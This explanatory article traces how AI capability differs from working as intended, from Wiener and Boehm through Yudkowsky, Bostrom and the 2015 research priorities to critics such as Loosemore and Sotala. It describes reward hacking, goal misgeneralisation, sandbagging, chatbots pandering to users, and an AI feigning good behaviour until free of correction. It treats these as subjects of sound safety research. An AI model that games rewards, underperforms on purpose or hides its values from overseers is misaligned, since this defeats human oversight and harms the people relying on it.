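# Capability and design correctness in AI: why a capable system may not work as intended

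## What "capable" and "works as intended" mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when it tries to perform a given task. Its design correctness is whether it has been built to do what its makers intend in all the conditions it will meet, including those nobody has tested. Evaluators usually express capability as a success rate, such as the share of exam questions that a system answers correctly. Design correctness has no comparable number because it also covers situations that have not happened yet. Capability is weaker evidence of design correctness in an AI system than in an everyday device such as a kettle, largely because of how developers make AI systems.

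### How developers make a model

The developers of a modern AI model cannot point to the line of code that performs a given task, as an engineer can point to the line of a payroll program that computes the tax. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models are developed. A model is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's preferences among answers or from an automatic check of,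 for example, a mathematical result.

Developers choose the data, the network and the scoring rule, but no one writes out the model's behaviour line by line. The training procedure searches for weights that score well, so one would expect the finished model to score highly, whatever its weights are doing to produce that score.

A claim about capability needs a set of trials and a rule for what counts as success, and it holds for the conditions of those trials. It also describes what a model can do when it tries. A model may perform below its capabilities in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so a failure is rather weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. A success is better evidence that it has the skill, provided the test questions were not in its training data.

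### Specification, verification and validation

Judging whether a system works as intended requires a specification, which is an explicit statement of how the system should behave. Specifications are easy to write for some tasks. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of picking out the tiles in a CAPTCHA test that contain a traffic light. For many other tasks, the designers' intentions have nuances that are hard to express in precise mathematical language.

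AI researchers took the terms verification and validation from software engineering. Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification. Validation is checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the real need. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) expresses verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation, which it calls validity, as "Did I build the right system?" The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials, uses the same two questions. It includes both checks in assurance, the process of establishing that a system performs as intended. Developers may set out the outcome as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe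 for a stated use.

Verification in its strictest form is a mathematical proof, and Russell and colleagues give the general shape of the theorem. If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ:

φ(environment) ⇒ ψ(behaviour)

For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ might be "the floor is level, dry and free of stairs", and ψ might be "the robot passes over every part of the floor within an hour". A proof that φ implies ψ would cover every room that fits φ, including rooms where the robot has never run, which no list of successful trials could do. (How far such proofs are available for AI systems that learn is a separate question.) But even with a flawless proof, the robot can still go wrong if the room doesn't fit φ, or in some respect that ψ doesn't cover.

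One possibility is that φ is false. For example, the house may have a staircase, and the robot may fall down it and leave half the floor dirty. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply. A false φ can also lead to harm even when the robot meets its requirement. If a dog has made a mess on the carpet, a robot that passes over every part of the floor will spread the mess through the house. This is less of a worry for conventional software, where φ describes a fixed and known machine, than for a robot, where φ describes a world that its designer only partly knows.

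The other way is that φ holds and the system satisfies ψ, but ψ was not what anyone wanted. Russell and colleagues take an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. If a robot is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its container, it will collect the dirt, dump it on the floor and collect it again for as long as it runs.

Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt, the robot needs ten minutes to collect it, and dumping it back out takes no time. In an hour, a robot that cleans the room and stops collects 100 grams, while one that keeps dumping the dirt and starting over collects 600. The second robot does six times as well by the requirement as written, yet on average half the dirt is on the floor during that hour. Its navigation, suction and planning all work correctly, and proving that it collects as much dirt as possible would also prove that it dumps dirt.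 The fix is to base the requirement on how clean the floor is instead of how much dirt the robot collects.

Russell and colleagues explain that there is no straightforward way to catch such errors by verifying the specification, because a proof that ψ leads to desirable behaviour would need a formal definition of "desirable", and none exists. They add that software engineers commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code. Validation therefore relies on other methods, such as asking the people concerned, trying the system out and looking for loopholes in the requirement.

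For a design to be correct, the requirement ψ must capture what the makers really want, the system must satisfy ψ whenever φ holds, and φ must hold wherever people use the system. A success rate is mostly evidence about the second condition, and only for the cases in the test.

### What "intended" can refer to

People may agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it works as intended, because "intended" can mean what the makers want, what they wrote down, or what the code or training signal rewards.

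The repaired vacuum cleaner shows how a reward signal can differ from both the written requirement and what the owner wants. The owner wants a clean floor, and the designers have now written "keep the floor clean". But the software can't measure cleanliness directly. Suppose its sensor sees only the patch of floor in front of the robot. The robot can then earn a perfect score by finding one clean patch and parking facing it, without meeting the written requirement or giving the owner a clean floor.

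The sensor reading here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended result, and a system can satisfy it without achieving that result. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A company may want its chatbot to give truthful help, and may include honesty in its guidelines, but train the chatbot by rewarding answers that users approve of. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that such training can teach a chatbot to pander to each user's opinions.

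Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built the gap into a set of test environments for reinforcement learning in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each environment gives the learning system a reward it can observe and also contains a hidden performance function, which measures whether the system behaves in the safe way the researchers want. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification when the two functions differ, and one of robustness when they agree but the difficulty has another source, such as a change of surroundings. This method requires researchers to know the right answer and write it down as a function, which usually nobody has managed to do outside a laboratory.

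CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* divides the problem slightly differently, into the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. DeepMind researchers proposed a similar division into wishes, blueprint and behaviour, according to Analytics India Magazine. Both schemes treat the written requirement and the training signal as one item. This is harmless when the designer types the objective straight into the program, but less so for a chatbot, whose written guidelines and training reward are separate and can conflict.

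Listing behaviour separately, as both schemes do, is still useful because a system's behaviour can depart from even a faultless training signal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be correctly rewarded for clean floors but trained only in homes where all the dirt lies under the dining table. It may learn to seek out tables. In a home with a dirty hallway, it would then steer expertly to the table and clean there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

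The right repair depends on where the fault lies. When a system exploits a loophole in its objective, DeepMind (2020) attributes the error to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. As a learner, the system has done well, because it has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. The same episode can therefore be evidence of both high capability and a design error.

### Reliability and alignment

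People may also say a system "doesn't work as intended" when it pursues the right goal but repeatedly fails to achieve it. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from its average success rate.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an example to distinguish reliability from capability. A model attempts each of ten tasks four times. At first, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. It can get worse in two ways. In one, it solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, so it has lost the ability to solve three tasks. In the other, it can still solve all nine tasks, but each only on some attempts, so it is as capable as before but less reliable.

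An average can hide the difference. If the undependable model succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts, both versions have a pass rate of 60%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a measure that tells them apart. For T tasks, where p_t is the share of attempts at task t that succeed, consistency of outcome is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

This equals 1 when the system always solves or always fails each task, and 0 when it solves every task half the time. The model that lost three tasks scores 1. If the undependable model solves six tasks in three of four attempts, three tasks in two of four, and the last task in none, it scores 0.25. A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, as it should on a measure of consistency.

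Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change, such as when a user rewords a request. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its record. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how bad the failures are. It deserves separate attention because most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) are benign and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out.

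Rabanser and colleagues leave the alignment of a system's values out of their measures, with good reason. Alignment is the match between what a system is trying to do and what its designers or users want it to do. "Trying" here means that the system's behaviour tends towards a certain result across varied circumstances. It need not imply anything like human purpose. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. For that reason, much current research settles for a working definition based on behaviour alone.

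Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that many authors call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, so any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. Others use the word only for the outcomes a system works towards. The broader usage makes alignment almost the same as reliability. The narrower one preserves a distinction that Jha and colleagues think important, between harms from incompetence, which more competence tends to fix, and harms from misdirected competence, which it may make worse.

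A taxi ride, with a meter that charges by the mile, supplies an example of each combination.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | The driver knows the city and takes the shortest route every time. | The driver knows the city and takes a long way round every time, to run up the fare. |
| **Unreliable** | The driver means to take the shortest route but often gets lost. | The driver means to run up the fare but gets lost, and some trips come out short by accident. |

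Only the driver who is both reliable and aligned does the job as the passenger intends. But a passenger who is new to the city and notices only whether the taxi arrives cannot tell that driver from the skilled cheat, since both reach the address every time. To tell them apart, the passenger would need other evidence, such as a map of the route or a look at how the driver behaves when the fare is fixed in advance. An evaluator who has only a model's test results is in much the same position. The results may leave no doubt that the model can do the work, yet fit several quite different accounts of what its training has produced. The question is then what we can conclude about a system's design from its success at a task.

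## How AI safety came to separate the two questions

Well before anyone spoke of "AI safety", writers on automation noticed that a machine could be good at its task and bad for its owner. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), describes a bottle factory whose program maximises productivity. The factory makes bottles very efficiently, but by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has an enormous stock he can't sell and goes bankrupt.

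### Wiener and the machine's purpose

Wiener was arguing against the view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people will therefore always control the machines they make. His main counterexample was a program that learns to play checkers (draughts). The program scores each possible move on a few factors, such as the pieces it would gain or lose, and gives each factor a numerical weight. From time to time it stops playing, goes through the record of past games and works out which weights best fit the games that were wins. The programmer picks the factors, but nobody picks the final weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, Wiener reported, such programs could clearly outplay the people who wrote them. (They were still clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy at every stage.)

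The rules of checkers define winning, so nobody needs to worry about the program's aim. Wiener's next example was push-button war, where the aim is much harder to specify. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. Enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, so the machines would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win on points. More practice would only make it better at winning on points.

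Wiener advised making certain that the machine's purpose is the one "we really desire", and not something that only resembles it. He gave this advice for machines that act so fast that people cannot step in once the machine has started. A careless instruction does little harm if the owner notices the unsold bottles in the first week.

But the owner has to notice. Wiener compared people who lack this information to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. He thought learning machines made the problem worse, since their designers lose track of many of the steps the machines take to reach their conclusions. So he had two separate worries, that people may give a machine the wrong purpose and that they may not understand what it is doing.

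### Boehm's two questions

Software engineers drew a similar distinction after more ordinary failures. Barry Boehm of the engineering company TRW wrote about it in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the 1984 article with an earlier form of the two questions that Russell and colleagues ask about AI systems: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

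Suppose a company orders a payroll program, but the requirements mistakenly list last year's tax rates. A program that follows them perfectly will pass verification and still pay everyone the wrong amount. Validation should catch the mistake, because it compares the program with what the company needs.

Boehm wanted engineers to find problems early, while they are still relatively easy to fix, so engineers verify in stages, checking the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. This method assumes that at each stage someone has written down something that others can check. That is true of a payroll program but only partly true of Wiener's checkers program, because nobody can state in advance what its weights ought to be.

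### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) applied a similar division to the whole project of building a mind. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the work. Yudkowsky wrote that the goal of AI research is to understand intelligence and create a mind that equals or surpasses a human one, and that whether this mind will benefit the world is "another question". He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that helps people and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

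Yudkowsky thought that such systems might soon go far beyond the human level, so he rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such a safeguard would work for a while and then fail as the AI improved. Therefore, if a weak system behaves well because it is weak, its behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

He also did not want programmers to give the AI a fixed list of right actions. He imagined a world in which people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A programmer from either party might be tempted to build in that party's rule. A Friendly traffic controller would instead aim to reduce accidents, and would send cars to whichever side turned out to be safer, even if its programmer had believed otherwise.

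In Boehm's terms, Yudkowsky wanted a system that could make up for some of its designers' mistakes in validation. It could not make up for all of them, because the requirement "fewer accidents" could itself be wrong. A controller could eliminate accidents by closing every road.

### Philosophical failure and technical failure

Yudkowsky developed these ideas in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford University Press book. When he circulated a draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 work.

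The chapter describes a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to conclude that an AI will do something because it can. His example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligent AI could build one the size of a city. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the AI would also want to build them. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in more serious arguments. Some people reason that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and others that it would cure diseases, simply because it could.

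Yudkowsky then divides the ways an attempt at Friendly AI can fail into two informal classes. In a philosophical failure, the designers try to build the wrong thing, so even success would help nobody. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its designers think it does.

His example of a philosophical failure is an AI whose programmers build in their favourite political system. Many early supporters of communism combined a value judgement, that it is good for people to be happier and richer, with a sincere factual belief, that communism would make them so. Programmers who made communism the AI's goal would fix both in place, so the AI would have no reason to change course even if it later learned that the belief was false. As in the case of the traffic controller, the programmers would have specified a means instead of an end. The same goes for libertarianism or any other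 political system.

For technical failure, Yudkowsky takes a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then building more powerful machines that value the happiness so recognised. Yudkowsky asks what a network that has learned from smiling faces would make of a tiny picture of a smiley. It might respond just as strongly. While the AI is weak, it can get the response it values only by doing things that make people smile, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it could get far more of that response by covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. (Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one particular algorithm.)

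These classes partly match Boehm's two questions. Philosophical failure corresponds fairly well to a failure of validation. Technical failure corresponds less closely to a failure of verification, because the smiley-face AI may run exactly as its programmers wrote it. Their mistake is to believe that the network detects happiness. One could also say that they gave the AI the wrong target, which would make the same case a philosophical failure. Yudkowsky accepts that the border is thin and that a project can fail in both ways at once.

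The philosopher Colin Allen thought the classes were sound but not much use. In a commentary printed with a later version of the material, Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Allen compared them to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". He pointed out that an AI that reasons explicitly would probably fail in different ways from one that learns implicitly, so anyone who wants to prevent failures needs to know how engineers will build it. His complaint seems fair, because the classes help describe what went wrong in a given case but don't help a designer find the fault in advance.

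### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with an old story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set until it labelled them all correctly. It then labelled the other 100 photographs correctly too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

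The researchers in the story were not careless about testing. If the network had merely been guessing, its chance of labelling 100 new photographs correctly would have been

(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

so the test ruled out luck about as thoroughly as any test could. It could not rule out the weather. In all 200 photographs, "there is a tank" and "the sky is cloudy" were either both true or both false, so a network that had learned either rule would get a perfect score. Only a different kind of photograph, such as one of a tank in sunshine, could tell the two apart. If tanks are as common on sunny days as on cloudy ones, a network that detects clouds will be right half the time, which is the result the Pentagon is supposed to have found.

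The story is probably not true. Yudkowsky notes that it may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, concludes that it probably never happened. The versions give no original source and differ on almost everything. Some date the research to the 1960s and others to the Gulf War. In a 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend", the tanks are in the sunny photographs and the empty woods in the cloudy ones. In other versions, the network picks up the time of day or a difference in film development.

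The essay does find a likely origin. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked this.

At about that time, in 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford worked on a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. An earlier report from the same research describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, so Fredkin's explanation is unlikely to apply.

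*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that Fredkin's talk was about this project, and that people who repeated his question gradually came to state it as fact. This is plausible, but the link between the talk and the project is a guess, and Fredkin was recalling events from half a century before. Even without this link, the contradictions and the lack of any source are reason enough to doubt the usual story.

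Real networks do make similar mistakes, though usually less dramatic ones. The essay cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained image classifiers on one collection of pictures and tested them on another. One classifier's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%, evidently because it had learned features of its own collection as well as features of cars. Another classifier in the essay recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark on the photographs. The tank story is therefore best treated as a thought experiment that shows how a perfect test score can mislead, but is not evidence of how often that happens.

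### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The tank network has no goals in any ordinary sense. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered artificial agents that do have goals, and how those goals relate to the agents' intelligence. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have nearly any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Intelligence here means, roughly, skill at working out how to achieve goals. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't fix its position on the other.

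It doesn't follow from the thesis that every pairing of intelligence and goal is equally likely, or that developers are likely to build any particular one.

Bostrom also allows for "some caveats". One plausible caveat is that an agent must be intelligent enough to represent its goal. For example, an agent with no concept of a prime number can't have the goal of finding large primes.

The thesis differs from Wiener's view that intelligence and obedience conflict. He compared the owners of intelligent machines to slaveholders, who want their slaves to be both clever and subservient but cannot fully have both. If Bostrom is right, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, including obedience.

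If the thesis is true, evidence that a system is intelligent is not enough to establish its goals. The thesis gives no reason to ignore evidence about how developers built the system, which might still be informative.

### The 2015 research priorities

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mainly concerned with minds far more intelligent than any that existed. Russell and colleagues explained the distinction to computer scientists in terms that also applied to the systems they were already building. They observed that AI research had so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". They listed verification and validity among their short-term priorities, and mentioned self-driving cars and automated trading as systems that need strong guarantees.

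They had a separate argument for readers who doubted that AI would ever surpass people at most cognitive tasks. People insure their homes against fire without thinking one likely, and a modest investment in safety research is likewise justified as long as the chance of such AI is not negligible.

They also added two questions to Boehm's pair. One was about security, or how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The other was about control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The control question returns to the condition Wiener attached to his advice, since designers who can notice and correct a mistake in time do not need to get the purpose exactly right at the start.

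Russell and colleagues drafted the priorities with help from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and the document became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The signatures are good evidence of broad support for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", but weaker evidence that the signatories cared about the difference between verification and validity, since the priorities also covered unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability.

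### From written programs to trained models

In 2015, it was still natural to imagine an AI system made of separate modules. Russell and colleagues described agents with different modules for predicting what will happen, judging how good an outcome is, and learning. Engineers might prove something about each module and then combine the proofs into a guarantee about the whole system. But Russell and colleagues warned that learning makes verification harder. Most guarantees from learning theory assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, which was not true of the Pentagon's photographs in the tank story. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantees can require impractically many examples.

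In 2008, Yudkowsky described technical failure as a failure to understand one's own code. Today's large models are generally single trained networks, with no separate module in which an engineer could look up the goal. Their developers can therefore understand every line of the training program and still fail technically, because they may not know what the resulting weights compute.

Philosophical failures also become harder to spot in a trained model. A programmer who builds in a political system has at least written down a goal that other people can read and object to. A trained model's effective target depends on many choices about examples and rewards, which may each look reasonable but together produce the wrong target.

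Boehm's method of checking each stage against the one before is also hard to apply to a trained model. Developers can write requirements for the model and test the finished version, but no person has written a design in between that an engineer could compare with either. Faults in what the model has learned therefore tend to be found late, although Boehm advised finding them early.

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 divides its research priorities into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. It treats verification and validation as parts of assurance, a broader term that suits trained models. Since developers cannot point to the code behind a given behaviour, they must rely on how the model behaves in tests and whatever researchers can discover about its weights.

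## The dispute over whether a capable system must work as intended

Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis face the same objection. If an AI is clever enough to cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, surely it is clever enough to see that nobody wanted it to. On this view, a very capable AI must work roughly as intended, because an AI that badly misreads its makers' intentions isn't very capable. Several critics made versions of this argument between 2006 and 2015.

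### The argument from competence

Hibbard, whose proposal had given Yudkowsky the example, thought the smiley-face story contradicted itself. It requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but, Hibbard complained, too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. In a June 2006 email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard argued that if reinforcement learning leads to a failure of intelligence, the AI is no threat to anyone, and if it leads to real intelligence, Yudkowsky needs an example that doesn't depend on the AI making a stupid mistake.

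Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a different story, in which an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the paper, argues that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence that its plan is a mistake has probably made mistakes of this kind throughout its development, in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

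Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of MIRI, argued most bluntly that an AI meant to be generally intelligent must work as intended or fail to be generally intelligent. He thought that very few possible designs could outsmart people, and that nobody would build one by accident. Engineers who succeeded would, in his view, have got many things right, including the AI's ability to work out an exact meaning from a vague instruction. He thought it would be odd if the AI used this ability everywhere except on its own instructions.

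These arguments overlap, and none of the critics sets out all the steps. The strongest version of the argument runs as follows.

1. A powerful AI must be good at forming accurate beliefs about many subjects and at making plans that use them.
2. One of these subjects is what people mean, so a powerful AI will know what its makers intended it to do.
3. An AI that knows what its makers intended will act accordingly, unless it has a serious fault.
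4. A fault serious enough to make it disregard their intentions would also spoil its work on other tasks.
5. An AI with such a fault would therefore never become powerful, or its makers would notice the fault and repair it first.

It follows that any AI that does become powerful will work as its makers intended. (They may of course intend something harmful. Kruel thought that nearly all dangerous AIs would be ones that malicious people had designed to be dangerous.)

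### Does a powerful AI understand what people mean?

Some very capable systems understand nothing about people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the chess computer *Deep Blue* as a prime example of narrow AI, since it beats people at chess but can't apply its skill to anything else. Such systems are no great problem for the argument, which concerns broadly powerful AI, but they do show that "capable" has to mean capable at many things, including dealing with people. The argument would not cover an AI that was superb at engineering but hopeless at conversation.

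Yudkowsky's side largely accepts that an AI that is general in this sense would understand its makers. In the 2006 exchange he agreed that a superintelligence could tell a tiny smiley from a human smile. But some writing from MIRI did suggest a more literal-minded machine. Loosemore's main example is a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who imagined a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise rules and acts in ways that violate common sense.

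Loosemore blamed this picture on an old idea of how AI would work. In what he called "canonical logical AI", the system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, draws conclusions from them by rules, and has a goal written in the same form. A badly worded goal can then lead it to a bizarre plan. He preferred a design he called "swarm relaxation", in which a very large number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement controls the outcome, so such a system would take much more account of context. He pointed out that no logical AI had reached human ability, and he counted the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm-relaxation intelligences.

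He was right to doubt that a capable machine would take its instructions literally. Today's large models are neural networks, closer to his second design than to his first, and they are good at working out what a loosely worded request means. But his count of seven billion is weaker evidence for the rest of his case, because people understand one another's intentions fairly well and still do not always act on them.

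In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala came to accept this part of Loosemore's argument, although he had previously defended MIRI's position. He imagines programmers who train an AI on harder and harder requests, from putting a red block on a green one, to turning off the lights, to writing a sonnet and discussing its first line. An AI that passes these tests must use a great deal of context to work out what the programmers mean. One that ignored context, as the dopamine story seems to require, would have answered the request for a sonnet by turning off the lights.

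### Does it act on what it understands?

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument with what became the standard reply on MIRI's side. He distinguished what an AI knows from what it aims at. A superintelligence may understand its makers' wishes better than they do, but this knowledge will not change what it does unless something in its design makes those wishes matter to it.

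An agent can use its knowledge of a person's intentions to help or hinder that person. A strong chess player works out her opponent's plan so that she can stop it, and the better she understands it, the worse he will do. A fraudster needs to understand what his victim wants. So the claim that an AI will do what we intended because it knows what we intended needs further support, and the critics offered several kinds.

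Hibbard's support was learning. Yudkowsky had claimed that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would, and he illustrated this with two small sets of examples. In the set that trainers label, three human smiles count as "plus" and twelve other things, such as dogs and boats, count as "minus". The AI later meets eighteen unlabelled things, including two human smiles and three tiny smileys. There are

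2¹⁸ = 262,144

ways to label the eighteen, and every one of them is compatible with a perfect score on the first fifteen. Most are absurd, and a learning algorithm that prefers simple rules would be unlikely to pick them. But "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" are both simple rules and, as with the tanks and the clouds, the trainers' examples fit both.

Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them if it were reinforced for doing so. That is plausible, but intelligence only affects how well the AI learns, and the designers still have to supply the right reward. The reward for agreement is also a proxy, and Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might satisfy it with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

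Hibbard's own later example seems to concede the point. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) imagines a company whose AI understands society far better than any person could. The chief executive, who can't follow its reasoning, tells it to maximise profits. The AI knows that people disapprove of killing and stealing, but it will do both if it can work out how to avoid the legal consequences. Hibbard concludes that designers must put social norms into the AI's instructions, and he credits Yudkowsky with early warnings of this kind of danger. The book lists MIRI as one of his affiliations. He still thought that AI should learn human values from people, but the harm in his example doesn't come from a lack of intelligence.

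Loosemore also argued from consistency. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its makers protest that the dopamine plan results from a programming error, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong in this case. To carry out the plan anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not, and Loosemore doubted that any coherent mind could do this.

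A reader of his essay replied with a counterexample in which the programmers want benevolence but write code that maximises some other quantity, which the reader called B001. The AI may correctly believe that its programmers would have preferred a different quantity, B002, but changing its goal to B002 would not produce more of B001. The AI can therefore act on its programmers' mistake without believing anything false.

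Loosemore's argument does hold for an AI whose goal is to do what its makers meant. Their protests would be evidence about that goal, so ignoring them would be irrational. He seems to have had such an AI in mind, since he suggested "checking code" that compares each plan with what the programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI might get the programmers' approval by rewiring their brains, and Loosemore asked why it didn't check with them first.

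There is no good answer to this question in Yudkowsky's example if the checking code covers every action and overrides everything else. But programmers would have to write code that counts persuasion, withholding information and many other things as actions that need approval, and that correctly identifies real approval. Another comment on Loosemore's paper made the point that the disaster stories are only illustrations. Designers can probably block any one of them, but they can't expect to foresee every failure.

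The premise that an AI will act on what it knows about its makers' intentions is true of some possible AIs and false of others. Which kind developers end up with depends on how they build it, and the AI's intelligence does not determine this.

### Would a fault show up in time?

The critics can still argue that even if an AI could understand its makers and disregard them, it might do so early enough for somebody to notice.

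Kruel's slogan oversimplifies the question by treating "works as intended" as a single property that a system has or lacks. Bensinger objected that a device can fail in some respects while succeeding in others. A car with bad brakes, for example, may have an excellent engine. If an AI's makers intend it to plan well, learn quickly and be kind, they may get only the first two. Bensinger also thought that small errors would usually damage an AI's benevolence more than its intelligence.

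Sotala described how a fault might stay hidden. An AI whose values differ from ours might realise that we would change them if we knew, and so behave well until it was free to do otherwise. This assumes the AI already has the wrong values. To explain how it could acquire them, he proposed what he called the Degrees of Freedom Thesis, which holds that the same lessons are compatible with several sets of values that lead to the same behaviour in tests but diverge once the AI is much more intelligent.

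He gives a human example. Someone with strongly psychopathic traits told him that, until rather late in life, they had thought other people cried as a deliberate social strategy. They had still been socially successful and even charismatic, and they discovered their mistake only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. This is only one anecdote, and the person did eventually correct the mistake, but it suggests that a long record of suitable behaviour can rest on badly wrong assumptions that nobody would have guessed from the behaviour.

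Sotala also considers whether people behave well mainly because others reward and punish them. If so, an AI that learned from human conduct might learn to behave well only when someone could hold it accountable. It might also lack the needs that keep human values from changing. For instance, people who enjoy meat are slow to accept strong claims about animal rights, and an AI that doesn't eat might revise its views much faster.

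None of this led him back to his old position. He distinguished the Indifference Thesis, that an AI can harm us merely by not caring about things we value, from the Difficulty Thesis, that even careful designers may fail to make it care. He thought most people would accept the first, and he now defended only a weak version of the second, that human values are harder to learn and adopt correctly than most other concepts. He had come to think that if some of the brightest people worked on the problem cautiously, they would probably solve it.

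The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was even more optimistic. Sotala quotes his Value Learning Thesis, that an AI will very likely show human values in practice if people teach it consistently and thoroughly while it grows to human-level intelligence. Goertzel limited the thesis to AIs with little computing power beyond what they need to meet their teachers' requests. This condition seems important, because an AI with plenty of spare computing power could more easily model its teachers and tell them what they want to hear.

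The dispute depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. Kruel observed that each generation of software had been better than the last at understanding what people mean and at doing it. He asked why one generation should suddenly be superhumanly good at the understanding and catastrophically bad at the doing. He expected his opponents to answer that an AI would improve itself very fast, and said he would agree with them about the danger if he accepted such a jump.

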